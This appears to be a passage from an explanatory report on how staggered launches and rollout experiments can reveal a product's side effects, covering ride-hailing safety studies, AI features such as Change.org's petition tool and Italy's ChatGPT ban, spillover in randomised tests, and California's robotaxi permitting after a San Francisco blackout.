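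An earlier study by Li and colleagues had found the opposite, that Uber's arrival reduced congestion in American cities. It compared whole metropolitan areas up to 2014 by the year Uber entered. Erhardt and colleagues object that ride-hailing concentrates in city centres, so a metropolitan average can hide its effect. They also object that an entry date doesn't show how much people used the service. Both results could also be true in different places, since San Francisco is unusually dense and has good public transport for ride-hailing to draw passengers from.

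### Do ride-hailing launches save lives?

Ride-hailing could reduce traffic deaths by taking drunk people home, or increase them by putting more cars on the road. Several teams have compared deaths before and after Uber entered each city or county, and *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and Davis, 2021) summarises their results. Studies of California and New York City found fewer deaths. One nationwide study found no association, and in another the direction of the association depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Barrios and colleagues found that deaths rose.

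Anderson and Davis suspected that entry dates were a poor measure of Uber's presence, because a city with ten drivers counts the same as a city with ten thousand. Uber gave them monthly trip counts for small neighbourhoods across most of the country, and whether Uber had entered an area explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in trips. When they repeated the usual analysis with entry dates, they got eight estimates, some positive and some negative, none statistically significant. With the trip counts, they found that ride-hailing had reduced alcohol-related traffic deaths by 6.1 per cent and all traffic deaths by 4 per cent. A later version put the reduction at 5.4 per cent in the areas where ride-hailing operates, according to Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023).

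The same problem can affect any product that people take up gradually. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of software developers at a company that had told staff to use AI, illustrates it with a simulation. Each simulated developer's output jumps on the day they start using AI. If the researchers line up the developers by the date of the company's order rather than by each developer's start date, the jump looks like a slow rise that could have many causes.

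Trip counts measure exposure better, but using them loses part of what made the launches useful as experiments. Ridership depends on how an area is changing as well as on Uber's decisions, and a neighbourhood that attracts younger residents might have both more Uber trips and fewer drunk drivers. Anderson and Davis partly deal with this by comparing areas within the same state and month. They also found that the effect was concentrated at nights and weekends, when drunk driving is most common. But they relied on Uber for the data, and Uber's staff had the final say over what to release.

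Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2023), in *The Cost of Convenience*, value the lives lost to ride-hailing at $5.3 billion to $13.2 billion a year, while the later version of Anderson and Davis's paper values the lives saved at $6.8 billion. More than a decade after Uber began, studies of its city-by-city launches had not settled whether it makes roads safer. Researchers who use robotaxi launch dates to estimate the effect on total traffic deaths will probably have similar trouble.

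### AI features that reached some countries first

In 2023, the petition website Change.org added an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada had it by 2 October, and Australia got it eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used the delay to measure the tool's effects, with Australia as the comparison.

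The typical petition became 49 per cent longer, and petitions became 23 per cent more similar to each other on average. Independent raters thought petitions written with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive, but the petitions did no better with the public. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, though this is within the margin of error (a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3).

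Similarity only shows when petitions are compared, and a random 1 per cent test would produce too few AI-drafted petitions to make the site as a whole look less varied. A company could still find the problem by comparing those petitions with one another, if it thought to do so. But it wouldn't learn how readers respond when more than half of new petitions come from the same tool.

For 26 weeks before the full launch, Change.org tried the tool on some of its users and refined the instructions given to the language model. The researchers had to leave those weeks out because they didn't know who had access. Change.org knew, so it could have compared users with and without the tool, which was a better experiment than the one the researchers had.

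Google's AI search summaries also launched first in the United States, in May 2024, and expanded abroad that August. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) examines their effect on Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums. Comparing countries would have been difficult because Americans and foreigners write in the same forums, so the study compares ordinary forums with adult ones. It finds that comments in ordinary forums rose by 12 per cent relative to those in adult forums after August.

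Americans had already had the summaries for about two and a half months by the end of July, so the study's "before" period is not a clean baseline. Moving the start date to May gave an estimated rise of 10.1 per cent. The two dates produce similar estimates, but neither separates the effect of the American launch from that of the international one.

### What happened when Italy lost ChatGPT

A ban in one country also lets researchers compare places with and without a product. Italy blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns for about a month in spring 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found no systematic change in Italian users' total activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and concluded that any disruption was short-lived.

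This is weak evidence that ChatGPT made no difference to programmers. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that the ban did not affect GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code. Some Italians may also have used ChatGPT by disguising their location. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people had had time to reorganise their work around it. The same ban today would probably be much more disruptive.

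The ban is also too short to reveal slow harms. If a programmer gradually loses a skill by relying on a chatbot, a month without it exposes the loss but doesn't restore the skill. China, Russia and North Korea had gone without official access for longer, but they differ from Italy or the United States in so many ways that it is hard to believe outcomes would have moved in parallel if access had been the same.

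### Records that began before the launch

Like the Slovak publishers, the outsiders who found these effects used records that already existed for other purposes:

| Launch | Existing record | Time until the finding appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Explore Feed, 2017 | Publishers' traffic figures | 2 days |
| Change.org's AI tool, 2023 | Public petitions | About 2 years |
| Ride-hailing in San Francisco, from 2010 | Traffic speeds | About 9 years |
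| Facebook at colleges, 2004 | Student health survey | 18 years |

The publishers noticed the harm much faster because the losses were their own and they checked their figures every day, while nobody at the student health survey had the job of watching for Facebook's effects.

The companies could have consulted most of these records, or paid for new ones. Instead they mainly measured how people used their products, which can't reveal depression, traffic delays for other drivers or a newspaper's lost readers. A company that wants to detect such harms has to choose an outside measure beforehand, because difference-in-differences needs figures from before the launch. Hospitals, schools and police forces often have suitable figures going back years.

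The comparison also works only while some places still lack the product. The Change.org researchers had eleven weeks. In the Facebook study, researchers using the most reliable methods could follow the effect for only two survey rounds after the first, because by then every college had Facebook. When a company launches everywhere within weeks, both it and everyone else lose a comparison that could have revealed a slow harm.

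### When a launch affects the places still waiting

Difference-in-differences assumes that the launch does not affect the comparison place. In the scooter example, suppose that people ride scooters across the boundary and cause 5 of the 15 extra injuries in the second town. Without the app, injuries there would have risen by only 10, so the app's true effect in the first town is 20 a month. Researchers would estimate 15 and miss the 5 injuries the app caused in the second town.

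Spillover can also exaggerate a harm. Suppose the app attracts reckless riders from the second town to the first, which prevents 5 injuries in the second. Injuries there rise by 15 instead of 20, so the study would again report that the app caused 15 injuries in the first town, when it caused only 10. Ride-hailing could produce a similar error, since 70 per cent of the drivers in San Francisco lived outside the city. If a study compared San Francisco with a neighbouring city whose roads those drivers had left, it would overstate how much ride-hailing worsened San Francisco's traffic.

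Early Facebook was less affected by this than most apps, because people could use it only within their own college. Change.org is more exposed. If readers grew tired of petitions that all sounded alike and began to ignore the whole site, Australian petitions would have lost signatures too, and the comparison would have shown little or no harm.

Comparing places cannot detect a harm that affects them all equally. If fake videos deceived as many people in Britain as in the United States, comparing the two countries would show no effect, even if the harm were severe in both. Adding comparison countries, as Corpus and colleagues did with New Zealand and India, helps when one country is unusual, but not when the product's effects have reached all of them.

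## Can a rollout be designed to measure effects between users?

The study of Facebook's spread through colleges had to rely on the launch dates Facebook chose. A company that controls its own rollout can do better by choosing at random who gets the product. People with and without the product are then unlikely to differ much in other ways. But they can still affect each other, and an ordinary randomised test doesn't account for that.

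### Why an ordinary randomised test misleads

In an ordinary randomised test, or A/B test, a company gives the product to a random share of users and compares them with the rest. The comparison is fair only if the product has no effect on people without it.

Suppose a messaging feature leads each person who has it to send one extra abusive message a month to a randomly chosen user. The company gives it to 10 per cent of users and counts the abuse that people receive. Users with and without the feature both receive an average of 0.1 extra abusive messages a month, so the two groups look the same. At full release, that average will rise to one. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because the true difference between the groups is zero.

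When people compete for something scarce, the same kind of test exaggerates a benefit. An app that directs drivers to free parking spaces helps its users partly by taking spaces from other drivers, so the gap between the two groups includes both the users' gain and the other drivers' loss. If everyone had the app, much of the benefit would disappear.

A company deciding whether to release a product to everyone needs to know the total treatment effect, which is the average outcome if everyone has the product minus the average if nobody does. *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (2026) separates the effect on people who are eligible for a product from the effect on people who aren't. For a robotaxi, the second group includes passengers on a bus that it delays.

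### Randomising whole cities

The usual remedy is cluster randomisation, in which the company gives the product to everyone in some randomly chosen groups and to nobody in the others. The groups can be friendship circles, schools or cities. If people affect only others in their own group, the comparison between groups with and without the product is fair.

The main drawback is that the sample size is now the number of groups. Suppose a company launches in ten of 20 cities, and injury rates naturally differ between the cities with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the average. Even if each city has a million residents, the company has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in injuries only if the change is about 26 per cent or more. It would need nearly 130 cities to detect a change of 10 per cent. Measuring each city before and after the launch helps a great deal. If the changes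 over time differ between cities with a standard deviation of only 5 per cent, the company can detect an effect of about 7 per cent with the same 20 cities.

With very few cities, even a dramatic result may be luck. If a company launches in three cities out of six, and the product does nothing, there is a 1 in 20 chance that those three will have the three worst results. With two cities out of four, the chance that they will have the two worst results is 1 in 6.

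Links between the groups can also make the comparison understate the spillover. Suppose a fifth of each person's contacts live in other cities, and half of those contacts have the product. Then 90 per cent of a typical person's contacts have the product in a city where it is available, compared with 10 per cent in a city where it is not. If the spillover is proportional to the share of contacts with the product, the comparison captures only 80 per cent of it.

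Changing a product in some countries can affect users in others. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines a test on a recommendation system with millions of users. In a random quarter of countries, the system began to promote recently published content. Engagement with new content then also rose in some of the other countries, and it rose more where users' tastes had overlapped more with those in the test countries. The researchers attribute this to the system learning from everyone's behaviour together, so that what it learned about new content in the test countries changed its recommendations elsewhere. They caution that this is a correlation and not rigorous proof.

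A company can stop this kind of leak by training each version of its system only on data from that version's users. But each version then learns from less data and may perform worse than it would after a full release. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, separating the data removed more of the bias than cluster randomisation did, but sometimes introduced a bias in the opposite direction. Cluster randomisation avoided that opposite bias but gave wider margins of error.

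A company with few cities can also run a switchback test, in which it turns the product on and off for everyone in a city at random times and compares the two kinds of period. The test works poorly if effects carry over from one period to the next, for example if people keep arguing about an abusive message after the company turns the product off.

### Job seekers in 235 French areas

A cluster design is more informative if the company varies the share of people who get the product, because it can then measure the effect on people who don't have it. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, did this with a French employment programme in which private agencies helped young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months find lasting jobs. The researchers wanted to know whether these graduates were simply taking jobs that others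 would have got.

The experiment randomly assigned each of 235 local areas a share of eligible graduates to be offered help: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Within each area, the graduates who made up that share were also chosen at random. Graduates who were not offered help in areas with the programme could be compared with graduates in areas without it, and any difference would be spillover.

These were the differences after eight months, in percentage points:

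| Comparison | Contract of over six months | Any stable job |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates offered help, against others in areas with the programme | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| Graduates not offered help, against those in areas without the programme | −1.3 | −2.1 |

An ordinary test would have measured only the effects in the top row. Adding the two rows suggests that graduates who were offered help were just 1 point more likely to have a long contract, and 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job, than graduates in areas without the programme. The gains also faded over time. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme created a negligible number of jobs for its cost.

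The spillover estimates are uncertain. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the 1.3-point loss isn't significant. The researchers also couldn't tell whether graduates without help lost more where 75 per cent of graduates were offered it than where 25 per cent were. This comparison was the most relevant to density, but 235 areas may have been too few to make it.

The actual differences in density were also smaller than planned, because only about a third of the graduates who were offered help enrolled. Other job seekers, whom the study didn't follow, may have borne some of the losses too. The displacement was stronger where jobs were scarce and where graduates competed mainly with each other.

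No robotaxi company operates in anything like 235 separate areas. According to *Experimenting with Networks* (2025), researchers can make progress when people affect each other if the network contains enough nearly independent neighbourhoods, or if they know what form the spillover takes and need only estimate its size. A company without many separate areas therefore has to make assumptions about the form of the spillover.

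### Forecasting a full release from its first steps

*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) makes such an assumption and uses it to forecast the effect of a full release from an ordinary percentage rollout. The company doesn't need to know who is connected to whom. At each step, it measures the average outcome across the whole population, including people who don't yet have the product, so the average includes spillover.

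The method assumes that each person's outcome is a sum of contributions from small groups of neighbours, who can include the person themselves, and that a group contributes only if all its members have the product. As with harms that need several users to meet, the chance that all *k* members of a group have the product is *p* to the power *k*, where *p* is the share of people who have it. The average outcome is therefore a polynomial in *p* whose degree is the size of the largest contributing group.

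The polynomial is a straight line if each neighbour acts separately and a quadratic if pairs can act jointly. Cortez and colleagues give the example of an online "hangout room" for up to five people, where the polynomial would have degree five. That requires six measurements, one before the launch and five during it. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT's group conversations, which allow 20 people, could need 21.

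Suppose that pairs can act jointly, and that a company counts user reports of harm before the launch and at two steps. Each reading has a fixed weight in the forecast, which depends only on the shares at which the company took the readings:

| Share with the product | Reports per 1,000 people | Weight | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 36 | 360 |
| 10% | 10.3 | −80 | −824 |
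| 20% | 11.0 | 45 | 495 |
| **Forecast at 100%** | | | **31** |

The only quadratic that passes through all three readings is 10 + *p* + 20*p*², which gives 31 reports per 1,000 people at full release. A straight line through the first and last readings gives 15. Reports rose by 0.3 in the first step and 0.7 in the second, and using the quadratic means assuming that this acceleration continues.

Because the weights are large, small errors in the readings change the forecast a lot. An error of 0.1 in the middle reading moves the forecast by 8. A reading of 10.5 instead of 10.3 would bring the quadratic forecast down to 15, the same as the straight-line forecast. In a population of one million, chance variation in the number of reports would by itself give the forecast a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 51. A public holiday that slightly raised the number of reports during one step could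 distort the forecast as much.

The forecast is far more stable if the company measures at higher shares, such as 0, 25 and 50 per cent. The weights are then 3, −8 and 6, so an error of 0.1 in the middle reading moves the forecast by only 0.8. With the same million people, the interval would be about 29 to 33. But half the population would already have the product, so the company would lose much of the containment that a gradual rollout provides.

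Allowing larger groups to act jointly makes the forecast even more fragile. If the company fits a cubic to four evenly spaced readings between 0 and 20 per cent, an error of 0.1 in the third reading moves the forecast by 126. Cortez and colleagues advise choosing a low degree if the true one is unknown. This is sensible statistical advice, but it can be dangerous when a harm accelerates. In the example above, a company that fitted a straight line would expect 15 reports per 1,000 people when the true figure was 31.

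### What the polynomial leaves out

The paper's most important caveat is that the low-degree assumption generally excludes threshold and saturation effects. A threshold effect begins only when enough of a person's neighbours have the product, and a saturation effect stops growing after a certain number have it. Describing either one exactly can require a polynomial whose degree is as large as the size of the person's neighbourhood.

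The earlier blackout example shows how badly a forecast can fail at a threshold. Fleets of 100, 200 and 300 cars all get answers in 30 seconds, so a polynomial of degree two or less fitted through those three readings forecasts 30 seconds for a fleet of 1,200, when the actual wait is 20 minutes. More precise readings wouldn't help, because the small fleets show no sign of the queue.

The method also assumes that the network stays the same throughout the rollout and that each step shows its full effect before the next begins. In an example from Cortez and colleagues, LinkedIn may expand a feature from 1 to 20 per cent of users in five days. On that schedule, a harm that takes a month to develop would hardly affect any of the measurements. The researchers tested their method only on simulated data.

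In a follow-up paper, *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference*, Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu (2025) acknowledge that forecasts of this kind can have "prohibitively high variance". They propose concentrating the rollout in part of the population. A company willing to expose 15 per cent of people in total can first select 40 per cent of the population, then raise the share with the product in that group to 37.5 per cent. This brings the readings closer to full release without giving more people the product.

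Some people in the selected part have neighbours outside it who can't get the product, so the forecast will be too small if every joint effect acts in the same direction. Selecting whole clusters of connected people reduces this error, but connected people tend to be alike, so a few clusters may represent the population poorly.

The most extreme version of this design raises the share to 100 per cent in the selected clusters, making it a saturated test in several randomly chosen places. Researchers don't have to predict effects at high density from results at low density, so the test can reveal a threshold effect within a cluster.

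### Spotting spillover between steps

Detecting spillover is easier than forecasting its size. As a feature reaches more people, the average gap in outcomes between those with and without it should stay about the same if people don't affect each other. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a LinkedIn feature that improved the information advertisers use to choose whom to target. At first, members with the feature saw more advertisements than others. The gap shrank as more members got the feature, because advertisers' budgets hardly grew and the same advertisements were spread across more members with it.

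To check whether such a change could be due to chance, the researchers pair each member who had the feature at two successive steps with a similar member who had it at neither, and calculate the gap between the two at each step. If there is no spillover, it shouldn't matter which step a gap came from, so they swap the two gaps in randomly chosen pairs and repeat this many times. If the real change in the average gap is larger than almost all the changes produced by swapping, spillover is the likely cause. For the LinkedIn feature, the data from the 10 and 25 per cent steps gave strong evidence of spillover.

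This test assumes that outside events affect everyone equally and that effects don't carry over from one step to the next. Han and colleagues also offer a test without those assumptions. It uses only people whose own access didn't change, and checks whether their outcomes changed more when more of their friends had just received the feature. In simulations on a real network of 1,657 students, it was less likely to detect spillover than the test based on pairs.

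Neither test would detect the abusive messages in the earlier example. The gap between users with and without the feature is zero at both 10 and 25 per cent. Because the messages go to random people, having more friends with the feature makes no difference. Only the average for the whole population rises, from 0.1 to 0.25 extra messages a month. A company should therefore track that average as well as the gap, and compare it with the same weeks in earlier years.

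LinkedIn uses the test for spillover to decide which features need a more demanding experiment that divides its advertising market into two separate halves. This division removes much of the spillover between the halves, but LinkedIn can run only one such experiment at a time, and teams wait weeks for a turn. After a feature reaches 25 per cent of users, the test helps decide its place in the queue.

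### Using the steps to choose a model

A company that finds spillover still has to work out how it spreads, because different explanations can give very different forecasts. In *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out*, Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie (2023) use data from the rollout to choose between models of the spillover. They fit each candidate model to every step of the rollout except one, then use it to predict the missing step. They repeat this for each step and choose the model with the smallest average error.

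In simulations, the method was used to select among a correct model, one with no spillover and one with the wrong network. It selected a wrong model 12.6 per cent of the time when the rollout rose to 50 per cent in five equal steps, compared with 81.2 per cent when half of people used the product in all five periods. The amount of data was the same, so the improvement came from varying the share of people using the product.

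The method did worse when the simulated people differed from one another and conditions changed over time. It then chose wrongly 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for a standard method that ignored the order of the steps. Boyarsky and colleagues also point out that if spillover begins only when 51 per cent of people have the product, none of these methods can detect it from a rollout that stops at 50 per cent.

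Chen and Li (2024), in *Just Ramp-Up*, likewise found that combining steps with different shares makes estimates more accurate, while repeating the same share hardly helps. They calculated how much spillover a simple regression misses when it ignores the network. It misses practically all of it with data from a single step, and about two thirds with one reading before the launch and one at 50 per cent. If the rollout stops at 20 per cent instead, their formula implies that the regression misses almost nine tenths. More sophisticated models did better in their simulations, but these also improved a great deal with data from several different shares.

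### When the worse system wins the test

Spillover can distort the size of an effect. If two systems learn from the same data, it can also make the worse one look better in a test. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, worked out when this happens for some simple recommendation algorithms.

Suppose a website recommends one of two cleaning companies. Company A satisfies 80 per cent of its customers and company B satisfies 20 per cent, but the website has to learn this from customers' ratings. A "greedy" algorithm tries each company once and then always recommends the one with the higher average rating so far. There is a 4 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2) that A's first customer is unhappy and B's is happy. The algorithm then recommends B forever, because A's average is zero and B's can never fall to zero.

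A more careful algorithm keeps sending a few customers to the company that seems worse, in case the early ratings were misleading. When the two algorithms run side by side and share ratings, the greedy one learns from these experiments without running any itself. It soon recommends A every time, while the careful one still sends some customers to B, so the greedy algorithm wins the test. If the website then uses it for everyone, the experiments stop and the algorithm can get stuck recommending the worse company.

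Li and colleagues proved that the greedy algorithm's expected losses grow in proportion to the number of users when it runs alone, but stay below a fixed limit when it shares data with a suitable careful algorithm. They also found cases in which the test correctly identifies the better algorithm. If an algorithm is worse because it experiments too much, its own experiments also reduce its performance during the test, so it still ranks lower.

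A safety system could plausibly have the same problem. Suppose a chatbot company's old filter sends doubtful conversations to human reviewers, while a new filter decides everything itself and learns from the reviewers' past decisions. During the test, the new filter might look just as accurate and much cheaper. Once it replaced the old one, reviewers would make no new decisions for it to learn from, and it could slowly miss more of the new ways people misuse the chatbot.

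As a company gives more users the system that seems better, the average result for all users should improve. The researchers propose treating a decline as a warning to stop and investigate. Their proof shows that the decline must appear at some point between no release and full release when the greedy algorithm is tested against a careful one. It may appear late, because even a small share of users with the careful algorithm can supply useful data. A company should therefore keep some users on the old system for a while and continue to watch the average as the new one approaches full release.

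### Designs for robotaxis, social apps and chatbots

A switchback test of fleet size is probably the best way to measure robotaxis' everyday effects on traffic, because most of these effects stay within one city and clear overnight. A company could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to run 200 or 400 cars, and then measure bus delays. The coin toss matters because companies would otherwise run more cars on busy days, when buses are late anyway. If average delays vary from day to day by 15 per cent, 60 days would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 11 per cent. The test would probably not coincide with a blackout, so the company would still need to test its remote staff with simulated requests.

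Social apps are better suited to cluster randomisation, since a large company can choose from thousands of towns or schools. It could give a feature to nobody in some of them, to half the people in others and to everyone in the rest, as in the French experiment but with more places. Launching in New Zealand alone provides only one cluster, however many people live there. Fifty randomly chosen towns with the same total population would measure the effects much better, although more friendships would cross their borders. If the company has time for only a percentage rollout, it can use the tests for spillover to decide whether a feature needs the larger experiment.

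For chatbots, an ordinary randomised test is adequate when the harm falls only on the user, if the company measures the right outcome. For shared features such as group conversations, it should randomise whole workplaces or friendship groups. When it compares two versions that learn from users, it should keep each version's data separate if possible and otherwise watch the overall average. None of these designs solves the earlier problem of fake videos that deceive people in every country at once. The company would have to trace such harm directly, for example by marking the videos its product makes and investigating complaints about them from any country.

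## Who decides whether a launch may widen?

OpenAI needed nobody's permission to expand group chats from four countries to the whole world in November 2025. In most launches, the company that gains from growth also decides whether the evidence justifies it. This lets companies act quickly. Waymo restricted its whole fleet within hours of the San Antonio flood, and few regulators could have acted so fast. But a company bears only part of the harm from a bad decision. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article, argues that many side effects of robotaxis, such as pollution and surveillance, will probably fall on people who neither run nor use the service.

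Robotaxi companies have less freedom than chatbot companies because some governments make them get a permit before they carry passengers without a driver. How much protection a permit gives depends on which changes require a new one.

### California's permits

Two state agencies share the decision in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use (called deployment). The Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers, with or without a safety driver, and whether it may charge them.

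Under rules that took effect in April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage before it moves on, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. The mileage requirement is low. A hundred cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would meet it in under four days. It is also about a thirtieth of the 1.6 million crash-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a car would need to show that it has no more reported crashes than human drivers. Most of the evidence of safety therefore has to come from the safety case.

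California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the changes for which a company with a deployment permit needs new approval. They include a new area, a new type of road, a new vehicle model, different operating hours and an increase in top speed of more than 15 mph. For each of these changes, a robotaxi company has to update its safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles.

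A company with a permit for San Francisco can expand its fleet there from 100 cars to 1,000 without the DMV's approval, but it needs approval to run even one car outside its permitted area.

The DMV can, however, shrink a fleet after something goes wrong. Under the previous rules, its only formal penalties were to suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the agency had to negotiate a voluntary 50 per cent cut in the fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It can now order a company to run a smaller daily fleet in a particular area, use fewer types of road, operate for shorter hours or put a person on board, and can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

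Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official's message. During the San Francisco blackout, one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo. The new rule should make companies add staff as their fleets grow, because a 30-second answer is harder to guarantee with 1,000 cars than with 50. But it doesn't cover the cars' own requests for remote assistance, which caused the backlog during the blackout.

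Police officers can now also report a driverless car's traffic violation. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that the company must respond within 72 hours. The Assembly's paper points out that the rules specify no penalty for a violation.

### What companies have to report

Before 2026, companies largely stopped having to report to the California DMV when they moved from testing to deployment, just as their fleets were likely to grow. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) notes that reported test miles in California, with and without a safety driver, fell from a total of 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo was shifting its cars to deployment.

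Companies now have to report every deployed vehicle's mileage each quarter, so the DMV can work out how many cars each company runs. They must also report crashes and "immobilisations". An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it away, in person or remotely. Companies have to state whether several of their cars were immobilised at once, which can help reveal problems that become more likely as more cars operate in an area.

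The definition would still miss most of what happened in the blackout. Nearly all of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most about 63 would count. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes while it waits for an answer and then drives on doesn't appear in the DMV's figures.

The CPUC's broader measure counts any stop of two minutes or more in which the car needs outside help. Companies have had to report these stops every quarter since January 2025, but SFCTA found the first reports heavily redacted.

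### The blackout figures

At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, officials asked Waymo how many cars had stalled in the blackout. Its representative, Jack Stoddard, called the number a trade secret, and some of the audience laughed sceptically, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, Waymo gave the CPUC the number in a public filing. In a footnote, the company said it had chosen to disclose the number "after further review" and was not giving up its claim to keep such figures confidential in its quarterly reports or elsewhere.

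Waymo has some reason to be cautious. A raw count of stops includes cars waiting in ordinary traffic, so it can make a service look worse than it is. Years of detailed records could also show competitors where and when Waymo's business is strongest. But neither reason justifies hiding a citywide total, which the company could publish with an explanation.

The secrecy prevents outsiders from comparing disruption with fleet size. Waymo stopped publishing its local trip numbers in 2025. SFCTA complains that the CPUC's website has listed some companies' confidentiality claims as "under review" for more than three years. Remote assistance is just as hard to examine. US Senator Markey (2026) questioned the companies about it, called the industry "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators," and asked federal regulators to investigate.

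### A permit in five stages

SFCTA published its proposal in September 2025, three months before the blackout. A company would pass through five stages in each place, each with a cap on fleet size. It would move up only if it had driven enough miles and kept its rates of crashes, long stops and obstruction of emergency crews below set thresholds.

SFCTA expresses the fleet limits per 250,000 residents. The San Francisco figures below follow from its worked example, in which 50 cars per 250,000 residents comes to 170 cars:

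| Stage | Cars per 250,000 residents | Cars in San Francisco | Miles driven before entry | Two-minute stops per million miles, maximum for entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 100 | 340 | None | None set |
| Driverless pilot | 50 | 170 | 2 million with a driver | 5,000 |
| Commercial 1 | 100 | 340 | 1 million driverless | 1,670 |
| Commercial 2 | 500 | 1,700 | 2 million driverless | 250 |
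| Commercial 3 | 1,000 | 3,400 | 5 million driverless | 125 |

The pilot would run only in the evening, mostly in quiet residential areas and at up to 25 mph. Driverless cars would reach the city centre only in the last stage. A regulator could move a company back a stage after poor results, but could also consider who was to blame for a crash.

SFCTA calls the thresholds placeholders, and they would often misjudge a company with few miles. In its simulation, an imaginary company called Omicron has one minor collision in its first 309,000 driverless miles. This puts it over the limit of 132 per 100 million miles, the national average for human drivers, and moves it to provisional status. But a company as safe as that average would have a one in three chance of at least one such collision over the same distance. The test for deaths could instead miss a dangerous company, since one whose cars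 were ten times as deadly as the standard would still have about an even chance of driving the final five million miles without a death.

The experts who advised SFCTA distinguished between managing risk by limiting how many people are exposed to it and proving safety statistically. SFCTA says its proposal is mainly meant to manage risk.

It would have registered the blackout clearly. If 800 cars each drive 50,000 miles a year, the last threshold allows them about 14 long stops a day. If all 1,593 stops during the blackout counted, they would have used up nearly four months' allowance in one day.

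The warning would have come only afterwards, though. Between the first and second commercial stages, the fleet limit rises from 340 cars to 1,700. In the earlier example with twenty remote staff, only fleets of up to about 400 cars get prompt answers in a blackout. A company could therefore pass every test at 340 cars and then grow past the size at which a queue forms.

The limits also apply to each operator separately. Two companies at the final limit would together have 6,800 cars in San Francisco. That is more than the 6,000 that Uber and Lyft had on the road at their busiest in 2016, when ride-hailing was adding a third to the city's traffic delay.

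### The case against more conditions

Waymo argues that the blackout doesn't call for new CPUC rules, because the company has already changed how its cars and staff handle dark traffic lights. It also opposes having to attest again to 30 days of driving experience when it changes where or how its cars operate in ways that materially affect passenger safety plans. The CPUC introduced that requirement to make sure a fleet had driven on California's roads before it carried passengers, and Waymo says an established operator has already shown this.

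This is a decent argument about how a single car drives, but a much weaker one about density-dependent harms.

Delay can also lead to injuries. Judging by Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3.2 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would. If a regulator kept 500 cars off the road for six months, there would be about 40 more injury crashes, assuming every robotaxi mile would have replaced a human-driven one. If only one mile in three did so, as ride-hailing's record in San Francisco suggests is possible, there would be seven or eight more. A regulator should weigh these extra crashes, which are a good reason to prefer a quick test of a company's remote staff to a long wait for more miles.

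For now, SFCTA's proposal has no legal force. The CPUC opened a review of its robotaxi rules in August 2025 and was still conducting it a year later, while Waymo's San Francisco fleet kept growing. Unions that represent ride-hailing drivers also filed a complaint alleging that Waymo had carried unaccompanied children, and asked for extra requirements on its service. The CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026) explains that the agency can't make new rules in a complaint case.

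### What regulators did after failures

China reacted most forcefully. After the Wuhan stoppage, the national government suspended new driverless-car licences, stopped companies from expanding or starting new test projects, and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The pause also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had not stalled.

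The Star reported that China was issuing licences again by July. The pause stopped fleets from growing while officials investigated, which was sensible when outsiders didn't know whether other companies had the same fault. But the cause is still unpublished, so the public can't tell whether the companies had to fix anything before the government let them expand.

Texas had barred its cities from regulating driverless vehicles since 2017, so local officials could do little more than ask companies to change. In June 2026, EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that new state rules would require licences and emergency response plans, after robotaxis had blocked first responders. The rules gave the state, but not its cities, the power to withhold a licence.

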